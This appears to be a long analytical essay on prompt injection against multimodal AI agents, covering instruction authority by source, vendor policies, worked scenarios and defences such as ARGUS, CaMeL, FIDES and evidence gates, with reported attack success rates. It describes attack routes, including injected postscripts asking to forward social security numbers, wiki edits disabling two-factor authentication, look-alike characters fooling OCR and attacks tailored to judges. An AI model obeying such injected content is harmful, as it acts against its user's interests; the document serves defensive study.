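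A conversion tool also influences the text, and it should count as a source if an outsider controls it, because the outsider could insert instructions. If the tool is merely inaccurate, the problem is fidelity. When a weak speech recogniser garbles the user's request, the request still comes from the user, but the agent has less information about what the user asked.

#### The cost of the rule

Applying the rule strictly soon leaves an agent with little it may act on. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a program that keeps one label for everything it has read so far. Once the program fetches a page from phony.com, the label includes phony.com, and trying to write the content to the user causes an error. Even without such strict settings, if one source in ten is untrusted and each task combines ten random sources, only about 35% of the results will count as trusted.

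A single label for everything is blunt because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the combined labels of all the inputs. It also discusses softer labels that estimate how much information the output contains from each source. These seem better suited to protecting secrets than to deciding what may instruct an agent, because a small amount of information can be important. For example, a 22-character account number is a tiny part of a long page but determines where a payment goes.

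Another way to limit the downside is endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, when a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the system could endorse those steps for that installation without letting them control what the agent does with the user's email.

Paraphrasing a stranger's instruction doesn't give it the user's authority, and paraphrasing private information doesn't remove the restrictions on it either. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a summary based on two records inherits the restrictions on both, so the agent may release it only to someone authorised to receive both.

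### The rule applied to seven kinds of input

The table applies these distinctions to common inputs. The last column assumes that the user has not asked the agent to follow the content.

| Input | Whose words it may contain | How extraction may change them | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The user's, and those of anyone the user quotes or pastes | Hardly at all | The user's for the user's own words, none for the rest |
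| PDF | Its author's, and those of anyone who edited it | A parser misses pictured text and picks up hidden text | None, unless the user wrote it as an instruction |
| Screenshot | The site owner's, advertisers' and commenters' | Shrinking and OCR alter or lose text | None |
| Live voice | The user's, and those of anyone within earshot | Speech recognition mishears words or merges voices | The user's for the user's own speech, none for the rest |
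| Recording | Those of anyone who spoke on it or edited it | As with live voice, and long pauses invite invented text | None, unless the user recorded it as an instruction |
| Video | The uploader's, and those of anyone in the picture or on the soundtrack | Software skips frames and blurs small text | None, unless the user made it as an instruction |
| Fallback transcript | The same as in the original sound | The replacement tool makes different errors, often more | The same as the original sound, never more |

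Most inputs can contain words from several people, so one label for a whole file or channel is often too coarse. Labeling each passage would be more useful, but software can't always tell where one person's words end and another's begin. It may be able to recover those boundaries in a screenshot from the page's HTML, but it has to infer them from the sound when one microphone picks up two voices.

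### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that the model should resolve conflicts according to each one's level of authority. This is close to the argument that authority depends on source, but the detailed rules also depend on format.

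OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. A category called "No Authority" ranks below all of these and contains tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text, and multimodal data such as images and audio. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless an instruction with authority tells it otherwise. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the May 2024 version also listed file attachments.

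OpenAI's treatment of the model's own messages is consistent with the least-trusted-input rule but stricter, because it denies them authority even when they derive only from the user's words. The rule on multimodal data assigns authority by format by default. Read literally, it gives a user's spoken command the same authority as a stranger's picture, so a voice product would need a standing instruction that gives the user's speech authority.

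Plain text presents the opposite problem, because unquoted text in a user's message normally has the user's authority even if someone else wrote it. OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to ...". In one of its examples, a user pastes an article with productivity tips and asks for an email summarising them. A postscript to the article contains an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether the user meant to include it as an instruction. This result depends on a rule separate from the ranking, under which the model should ask before any potentially costly action if the origin of an instruction is unclear.

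Another example in OpenAI's rules covers delegation that goes wrong. A user tells the model to follow security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. An IT department would hardly ever ask for this, so the model should check with the user before it changes anything. This is sensible, but the attack in the example is easy to spot. If the attacker had only replaced the address of a software download, the page would have looked normal.

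OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and considers the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so images and attachments probably still have no authority by default. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it only as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

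Another change concerns side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files. Controlling them used to be a fixed rule. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog lists it as a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. A user can now explicitly relax it, which makes it more important that the model correctly identifies whether the instruction to do so came from the user.

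The new version also gives an example of limited delegation, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop the payment if there is a problem with the bank details. The permission covers the usual payments, and an invoice cannot extend it.

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a few absolute limits but mostly describes factors and priorities for Anthropic's model, Claude, to weigh, in the hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, for example on tool integrations. It names three "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. The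 author of a web page or an attached PDF is not among them and so, by this standard, has no authority over Claude, whether the words arrive as text, sound or pixels.

The two companies therefore agree that a model may take instructions from the company that made it, the developer and the user, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. A ranked list is easier to test, because a researcher can put the same instruction at each level and compare the results. Judgment should work better in cases the rules don't cover, such as a handwritten note, but it also gives an attacker more opportunity to persuade the model. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling its models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level rules.

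Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### A photographed task list

A user photographs their own handwritten list of errands and asks an agent to carry it out. A rule that images never have authority would make the agent refuse this reasonable request. The least-trusted-input rule alone would have a similar effect if the system treated all images as untrusted, because the agent's plan would depend partly on the photograph.

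The user's request determines whether an agent may follow instructions in a handwritten list. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* allows a user to delegate to outside content, as in "follow this recipe", and counts the resulting actions as authorised within the delegated scope. The user can adopt the list even if their partner wrote it.

The scope is the list as the user would see it, which excludes a flyer at the edge of the photograph and faint text that only the model can read. An errand such as "do what the plumber's email says" is harder to judge because it passes the user's authority to someone else. The user wrote that line, so some delegation is intended, but they may not have read the email closely. The agent could reasonably show the user what the email asks for before acting on it.

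An agent can also misread an instruction it is allowed to follow. If it reads "pay Ann 150" on the list as 750, the user has still authorised only 150. Repeating the amount to the user before paying would let them catch the mistake. The agent doesn't need to do this for an errand like "buy milk", where a misreading would do little harm.

If the user sends only the photograph, the agent should describe the list or ask what to do with it, because the user has not yet told it to run the errands. OpenAI suggests that someone who sends an image alone may be hoping for a description.

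OpenClaw, by contrast, lists a request to read a file and do exactly what it says among the red flags for untrusted content. The two positions are compatible if the agent considers who is asking. The agent's owner can delegate authority to the file this way, but a stranger who emails the same request is trying to get authority they don't have.

### A bystander speaks during a voice request

A user says "send the report to Priya", and someone nearby adds "and delete the draft". The agent may receive a perfect transcript of both in one message labelled as the user's. Only the first instruction has the user's authority, however clear the second one is.

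If software that separates voices detects a second speaker, the agent can ignore the addition. Otherwise, OpenAI's rule for instructions of unclear origin seems to fit best. Under that rule, the agent should send the report but ask before deleting the draft, since deletion may be irreversible. If the agent asks aloud and accepts a spoken answer, the bystander can say "yes". A question on the user's locked phone would be much harder for someone else to answer.

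OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may train them to approve everything automatically, so an agent that hears a stranger ask for the time can answer without asking the user to confirm.

Permissions are harder to determine for a home device, because several people may have some authority over it. A guest might be allowed to turn on the lights but not to open the front door or order groceries. Authority therefore depends on both the person and the action, and a single "trusted" label for everyone in the household would lose that distinction. Even if the agent identifies a voice perfectly, it still has to check what that person is allowed to do.

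### A trusted file points to an image

Ghostcommit exploited a link from AGENTS.md to an image containing harmful instructions. AGENTS.md is a trusted file with an instruction to consult the image, so the image seems to have the same authority.

An AGENTS.md file has only the authority that the project's owners have given it, and only for certain purposes. It can set conventions for naming variables, but it can't authorise an agent to read passwords for an unrelated task. Anything the file refers to has no more authority than the file itself. For example, a style guide in AGENTS.md could properly refer to a picture for the project's colours, and the agent could use those colours without obeying anything else in the picture.

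The file's name is also weak evidence of who wrote a particular line. In a project that accepts contributions from strangers, one of them may have recently added the line that points to the picture. Version control records which account made each change, so software could give the new line only as much authority as its contributor has until someone with authority over the project approves it. A maintainer who approves the change without opening the picture has arguably not approved the picture's contents. As with white type in a recipe, the agent can read text that the person did not see.

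Approval should also apply to a particular version of the content. OpenAI notes that an attacker may alter a page after the user last checked it, and an image can also be changed without changing its name. If the software stores a fingerprint of the approved image, it can withdraw approval as soon as the file changes.

### A transcript names the wrong speaker

After a meeting, a manager asks an agent to carry out everything the chair decided. The transcript includes the line "Chair: cancel the contract with the caterer," but the speaker was a visiting salesman from a rival caterer. The transcription software got his words right but mistook his voice for the chair's.

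Here, the request gives authority to one person, the chair, and the agent relies on the speaker names in the transcript to know when the chair is speaking. Those names are also recovered content. Software produces them by grouping similar voices and matching them to participants, so they can be wrong like any other word in the transcript. A mistake can make the salesman's suggestion look like the chair's decision. It can also make the agent skip a real decision, which is usually less harmful but harder to notice.

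If the software names the right speaker in a meeting transcript 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name among 20 decisions is about 64%. The word error rate would not reveal this, since it doesn't count speaker labels.

How much the agent can rely on a speaker's name depends on how the software obtained it. In an online meeting, each participant's sound may arrive through a separate account, which is fairly good evidence of who spoke. If six people share one microphone in a conference room, the software has to guess who spoke from their voices. A participant saying "this is the chair speaking" is no better evidence, because anyone in the room can say that.

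The agent should therefore receive each name with the method used to determine it. It could file the minutes using a guessed name, but it should ask the chair before cancelling a contract.

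## Defences and what tests of them show

A rule about who may instruct an agent protects the user only if something enforces it. In the example of the shop banner about extended warranties, an input scanner is meant to catch the instruction before it reaches the model, while a defence inside the model is meant to make the model ignore it. A control on actions stops the order if the user never asked for a warranty, even if the banner has fooled the model.

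### Scanners that read differently from the model

An input scanner misses any instruction that the model can read but the scanner can't, such as one in slanted text. The scanner's average performance understates this gap, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. If a scanner catches 95 of 100 test images, an attacker who finds out which five it missed can use one of them every time, and the scanner then offers almost no protection against that attacker.

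Even a scanner that receives the same shrunken image or selected frames as the model may interpret them differently. Using the protected model as its own scanner would remove most of this difference, but an instruction that hijacks the model may also hijack the scan.

A scanner can also misread text in the attacker's favour. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, attacked an OCR checker with look-alike characters, such as letters from another alphabet that resemble Latin ones. The checker accepted all 200 attacks as trusted content, but rejected them all after the researchers added a table of easily confused characters and a comparison of image fingerprints.

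Some defences change the input instead of searching it. Lu and colleagues compared several in their benchmark, in which an inserted instruction tells the model to print a random string. Adding strong noise lowered the attack success rate from 25.1% to 7.6% for images and from 12.6% to zero for audio. But noise also damages the rest of the file, and the share of correct answers on harmless recordings fell from 65.7% to 41.0%.

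The researchers also had an editing model erase the inserted text. This stopped every image attack and all but 1.5% of the video attacks, with less damage to the content. But editing took 13 seconds per image and almost ten minutes per video, and they found no comparable editor for background sound.

Written warnings take almost no effort to add, but their effect is hard to predict. A system prompt instruction to watch for injections lowered the success rate of image injections to 10.7%, barely affected the rate for video, and raised the rate for audio from 12.6% to 27.9%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the warning draws the model's attention to the injected instruction.

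### How ARGUS steers a model

Lu and colleagues published the ARGUS defence with this benchmark in December 2025. It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer, rather than on pixels or sound waves, so the same method works for images, video and audio.

To build it, the researchers took inputs that contained both a user's question and an injected instruction. They completed each input twice, once with the answer the user wanted and once with the answer the attacker wanted, and recorded the activations *a* at the last token. They then trained a probe to tell the two cases apart with a score, *w*·*a* + *b*, which is positive if the model is following the attacker and negative if it is following the user. Probes at most layers were right almost every time.

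The weights *w* also give the direction in which the activations shift when the model follows the attacker. Pushing the activations the opposite way makes the model follow the user, but pushing too hard makes its answers worse. Lu and colleagues found several directions that separate the two behaviours and searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers.

ARGUS then works in three steps while the model writes its answer:

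1. In an early layer, a probe checks whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it finds none, ARGUS leaves the model alone.
2. In the middle layers, ARGUS shifts the activations towards following the user. It uses a fixed shift for the first token and the smallest sufficient shift for each later one.
3. In a late layer, a probe checks at the last token whether the model is still following the injected instruction. If so, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

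The smallest sufficient shift follows from the score. ARGUS subtracts α*w* from the activations, where

α = max(0, (*w*·*a* + *b* + τ) / ‖*w*‖²),

and τ is a safety margin. If the score is 3, the margin is 2 and ‖*w*‖² is 10, then α is 0.5 and the score falls to 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, exactly the margin on the user's side. If the score is already −4, α is zero and nothing changes.

The table shows percentages without and with ARGUS. An attack succeeded if the model printed the attacker's string exactly.

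| Input and model | Attack success rate | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.1 → 0.1 | 30.9 → 46.3 | 49.6 → 49.6 |
| Image, InternVL3.5-8B | 8.6 → 0.0 | 53.1 → 59.7 | 65.5 → 65.3 |
| Video, Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.2 → 0.1 | 25.4 → 37.8 | 37.6 → 37.6 |
| Video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.4 → 0.2 | 41.8 → 46.5 | 45.6 → 45.6 |
| Audio, Kimi-Audio-7B | 12.6 → 0.0 | 45.6 → 58.0 | 65.7 → 65.7 |
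| Audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.4 → 0.0 | 28.2 → 43.1 | 49.7 → 49.6 |

ARGUS stopped almost every attack while barely reducing performance on harmless tasks, and it added only 3 to 6 milliseconds per answer. The best of the other methods overall, training a model to prefer the user's instruction, let 1.4% to 2.3% of attacks succeed on the two main models. This training also cut correct answers on harmless images from 49.6% to 40.7%. ARGUS's result depends partly on its final check, without which 4.3% of image attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded.

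The test was easy in several respects. The models have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters and had no tools to misuse, and most of the attacks failed even without a defence. Every test attack was in plain black type or clear synthetic speech, opened with the same phrase and was meant to produce the same kind of output. The probes were trained on other phrases and tasks, though, so the result shows some ability to generalise.

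None of the attacks was designed to evade ARGUS. Lu and colleagues argue that evading it would be difficult without the model's weights, but anyone can download the weights of the models they tested. The detection probe is the obvious target, because an injection that gets past it also avoids the steering and the final check. The probe made no mistakes on the test data, but that is weak evidence that it would detect images or sounds optimised to evade it.

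The harmless test inputs contained no inserted instructions either, so the results don't show whether ARGUS would interfere when a user photographs a list of errands and asks the agent to do them.

### Tracking the origin of data with CaMeL and FIDES

Designers of controls on actions assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other, which has no tools, reads untrusted content, such as an email, and returns values that the program needs, such as a date or an account number.

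An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a security policy. An instruction in the email can corrupt the values taken from that email, but it can't add a step to the program.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets a single planning model keep making decisions during the task. It labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and it treats combined data as only as trustworthy as the least trusted input. It can store an untrusted document in a variable, so that the planner can pass the document to a tool without reading it. If the planner does read the document, the planner's context becomes untrusted, and the policy may then block actions such as sending money.

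Both teams tested their systems on text. Pictures and recordings cause difficulties that labels alone can't solve:

- **Misreadings:** If the reading model takes £150 on a photographed invoice for £750, the record of the value's origin is still correct, and a policy that allows payments from that invoice will allow the wrong amount.
- **Mixed sources:** With one label for a whole screenshot, a stranger's advertisement makes the bank's own text beside it untrusted too.
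- **Spoken requests:** CaMeL relies on a clean request from the user. If a microphone merges a bystander's words with the user's, the first model may write the bystander's instruction into the program.
- **Decisions that depend on the screen:** A computer-use agent often can't tell which button to press until it has a screenshot. A program written in advance has to leave such choices open, and the page can then influence them.

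### Separate evidence for the facts behind an action

The misread invoice leads to a wrong payment without any injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of failure hallucination-to-action conversion. It occurs when an unsupported claim that a model makes or adopts satisfies, replaces or conceals a condition for an action, and so changes what the agent does. The claim may be the model's own mistake or planted by an attacker. For example, an attacker could create a page that falsely claims to be the electricity company's official site. A filter that searches for instructions would miss the page if it contained none.

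In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed evidence-carrying agents as a defence. The model may suggest an action, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that the action is safe. Each type of action has a fixed list of conditions, called a schema. For a click, the button must exist at the position to be clicked, match the user's task and come from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user wants, and the attachments must be allowed.

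Separate programs called verifiers check these conditions. One examines the page's code, another runs OCR on the screenshot, and a third reads the accessibility tree. Each issues certificates that record what it found, where, how confidently and from what source. A simple program called the gate compares the certificates with the schema, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. It asks the user if evidence is missing but the action can be undone. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

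In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an agent to pay a bill at edison-billing.com, a plausible address that is not on the system's list of trusted sites. A GPT-5.4 judge, a language model used to decide whether an action was safe, allowed the payment because the user had named the site. The gate blocked the payment because the address was not on the list.

The user's instruction was genuine and carried the necessary authority, but there was no evidence that the site belonged to the electricity company. The protection therefore depends on whoever maintains the list, and a genuine supplier missing from it would also be blocked. In a more conventional case, a bill contained a hidden instruction to transfer money. The gate blocked the transfer because the certificate for the instruction's source marked it as untrusted.

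#### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the verifiers are always right. They show that the probability of an unsupported claim getting an action approved is at most

δ(schema) + δ(implementation) + Σ ε(*p*).

δ(schema) is the probability that the schema lacks a necessary condition, and δ(implementation) is the probability that something bypasses the gate. For each condition *p* that has no real support, ε(*p*) is the probability that a verifier confirms it anyway. If δ(schema) is 1%, δ(implementation) is 0.1%, and two unsupported conditions each have an ε of 0.5%, the limit is the sum of these values, 2.1%. This limit holds even if the errors are related.

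The bound is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it reproduced 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had listed under exact matching, and 88% under looser matching. The researchers reached 100% only after further repairs and a final check by an expert. The verifiers' error rates also depend on the attack. Before the fixes, the OCR verifier's error rate on look-alike characters was 100%, which made the bound useless for those attacks.

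Several verifiers can check the same condition. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is the product of their error rates, so two verifiers that each err 10% of the time would both err 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume only that each pair of verifiers is independent. That assumption justifies multiplying the error rates of two verifiers but not of three, because three verifiers can be independent in pairs and still all fail together more often than the product of their error rates.

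### How well the evidence gate held up

The researchers first attacked the verifiers directly, and 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. They then made four fixes and repeated the test with 17 kinds of attack. They also tested the system on 200 complete tasks, 60 of them harmless, and on 120 tasks in a live browser, 35 of them harmless.

| Test | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper 95% confidence limit | Harmless tasks allowed |
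|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the verifiers, after the fixes | 0 of 1,700 | 0.22% | Not tested |
| Complete tasks | 0 of 140 | 2.67% | 60 of 60 |
| Browser tasks | 0 of 85 | 4.3% | 30 of 35 |

The upper confidence limits show how high the true failure rate could plausibly be even though no failures were observed. For zero failures in *n* attempts, the limit is 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²), so it depends only on the number of unsafe tasks.

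The limit of 0.22% is evidence about further variants of the attacks tested, but only weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The 1,700 attacks consist of 100 variants of each of 17 kinds, and the researchers chose their fixes after learning which kinds worked. For any one kind alone, zero successes in 100 attempts gives a limit of about 3.7%.

Much of the protection came from combining verifiers. After the fixes, the accessibility-tree verifier still accepted all attacks of four kinds, but the gate blocked them because it also used other evidence. When the researchers limited the gate to one verifier in the complete tasks, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief succeeded.

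Combining verifiers fails if an attacker can deceive all of them. When the researchers attacked the accessibility tree and the OCR verifier together without the fixes, all 100 attempts passed the gate. With the fixes, none of 300 joint attacks did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the product rule no longer applies if an attacker controls the page's code, its appearance, its accessibility tree and the record of its origin. The owner of a malicious website already controls the first three. The remaining safeguard is the browser's own record of the address, together with a trusted list that the page can't change.

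The tests did not include audio or video. For a spoken account number, the gate might require two unrelated speech recognisers to produce the same number and a check such as CADV to detect no second speaker. But all three would use the same recording, so an attacker who could alter it might defeat all three at once.

### Results that developers report for browser and computer-use agents

Defences for commercial agents usually combine several of these approaches. Anthropic's "auto mode", for example, checks what Claude reads for injected instructions and has a separate classifier review risky actions before they run. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based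 prompt injection* also reports the result with auto mode.

If each scenario counts as one trial, zero out of 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9%. The 3.7% figure is presumably a share of attempts, because no whole number of scenarios out of 129 comes to 3.7%. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be higher.

Claude Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 5. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as more resistant.

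The table shows how much attack success rates (in percent) for slightly older models depend on the type of agent and the number of attempts. Anthropic published the figures for Opus 4.5, and the technology news site VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Agent | Attempts allowed | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
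| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |

The rows use different measures, so the lower figures for the browser don't prove that browsers are safer. The Opus 4.5 rates are the share of all attacks that succeeded, whereas the rates for 200 attempts show how often at least one attempt succeeded. The same test of Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment produced no successes in 200 attempts, so a result from one kind of agent can't be assumed to apply to another.

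In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect. That figure may not be comparable with the 3.7% for Opus 5. It may be a share of scenarios, since 40 out of 129 scenarios would be 31%.

#### Gray Swan's attack collection

The closest thing to an independent comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which collects successful injections from public competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each rate combines all three kinds of agent, so Astra's rate for computer use alone could be higher or lower.

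On a Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. This is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the attacks differ. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets and had rates of 20.0% on the smaller and 27.0% on the larger, which suggests that the larger set is harder. Opus 5 did much better relative to GPT-5.6 Sol than Astra did, but this comparison is rough because the tests used different attacks and safeguards.

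Single attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, somewhat more than the 2.0% reported. Successes therefore seem to cluster in a few scenarios where the model is especially weak, and an attacker who found one would succeed far more often than average.

OpenAI's internal test gives a more favourable result. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, so this test may resemble the training more closely than Gray Swan's test does.

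### Attacks tailored to a defence

Published defences that looked strong in fixed tests have repeatedly failed when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and choose a method it handles badly.

Zhang and colleagues built a GPT-5.4 judge modelled on Progent, a system that restricts what an agent's tools may do. The judge blocked all 40 unsafe actions in a standard test. They then wrote 30 cases aimed at its reasoning about trust, and it allowed 7 of them. In four of the seven, as in the electricity bill example, the user named a plausible but untrusted site. Two others mentioned an authority, such as an IT department that had supposedly recommended the site.

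The evidence gate blocked all 30 cases, but they were designed to attack the judge rather than the gate. In a separate test with 200 tasks, a simulated attacker found out when the gate had rejected an action and tried again up to five times, changing its wording or strategy. None of these attempts succeeded. The attacker had only a few strategies, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the gate would withstand a determined person who could invent new ones.

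The comparison with other language-model judges is less convincing. A simpler GPT-5.4 judge allowed 99% of unsafe actions, and the most careful version allowed 79%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the result for the Progent-style judge, which ran on the same model and blocked everything in the standard test. The results evidently depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of cases, so they don't show that language-model judges are useless in general.

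### Costs in blocked tasks, delays and confirmations

A defence that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score, so how well an agent still performs harmless tasks matters just as much. The first four rows of the table, from Lu and colleagues, show how many percentage points accuracy on harmless inputs fell with their two main models. The last three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who used different tasks.

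| Defence | Effect on harmless tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | −2.8 (image), −14.3 (video), −24.7 (audio) | 1–2 milliseconds |
| Erasing the instruction | −0.3 (image), −4.7 (video) | 13 seconds (image), almost 10 minutes (video) |
| Training against injections | −8.9 (image), −0.4 (video), −4.8 (audio) | None |
| ARGUS | No change | 3–6 milliseconds |
| Most careful GPT-5.4 judge | 29% blocked | 15 seconds |
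| Evidence gate, complete tasks | None blocked | Under 200 milliseconds |
| Evidence gate, live browser | 14% needed confirmation | Under 1 millisecond |

For an agent that checks 20 actions in a task, the judge would add five minutes and the evidence gate at most four seconds. Training adds no delay when the agent runs, but the developer has to pay for it in advance and repeat it for each new model. The table doesn't show that ARGUS needs access to the model's internals, or that somebody has to write the evidence gate's schemas and keep its list of trusted sites up to date.

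Adding a second defence can make an agent less useful without making it safer. Zhang and colleagues combined their gate with a prompt-based defence on 7,488 recorded tasks, assuming that all certificates were correct. The prompt-based defence caught nothing the gate had missed, but it reduced completion of harmless tasks from 100% to about 96%, a loss of roughly 109 tasks.

Confirmation requests leave part of the defence to the user. OpenAI gives its agents a policy that tells them when to ask for approval, for example before certain purchases or messages. In simulated workplace tests, the policy lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks did not fall.

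These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they measure accidents more than resistance to injection. The policy also works only if the model follows it. A hijacked model might send the money without asking, whereas a gate outside the model can hold the payment until the user replies.

OpenAI does not report how often the agents asked for approval in these tests, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement was worth the interruptions. In the browser test of the evidence gate, the user had to confirm 5 of 35 harmless page loads because the sites were not on the trusted list. At that rate, an agent that opened 70 pages in a day would ask for confirmation ten times. The operator could reduce this by adding more sites to the list, but the gate would then accept pages from those sites without confirmation.
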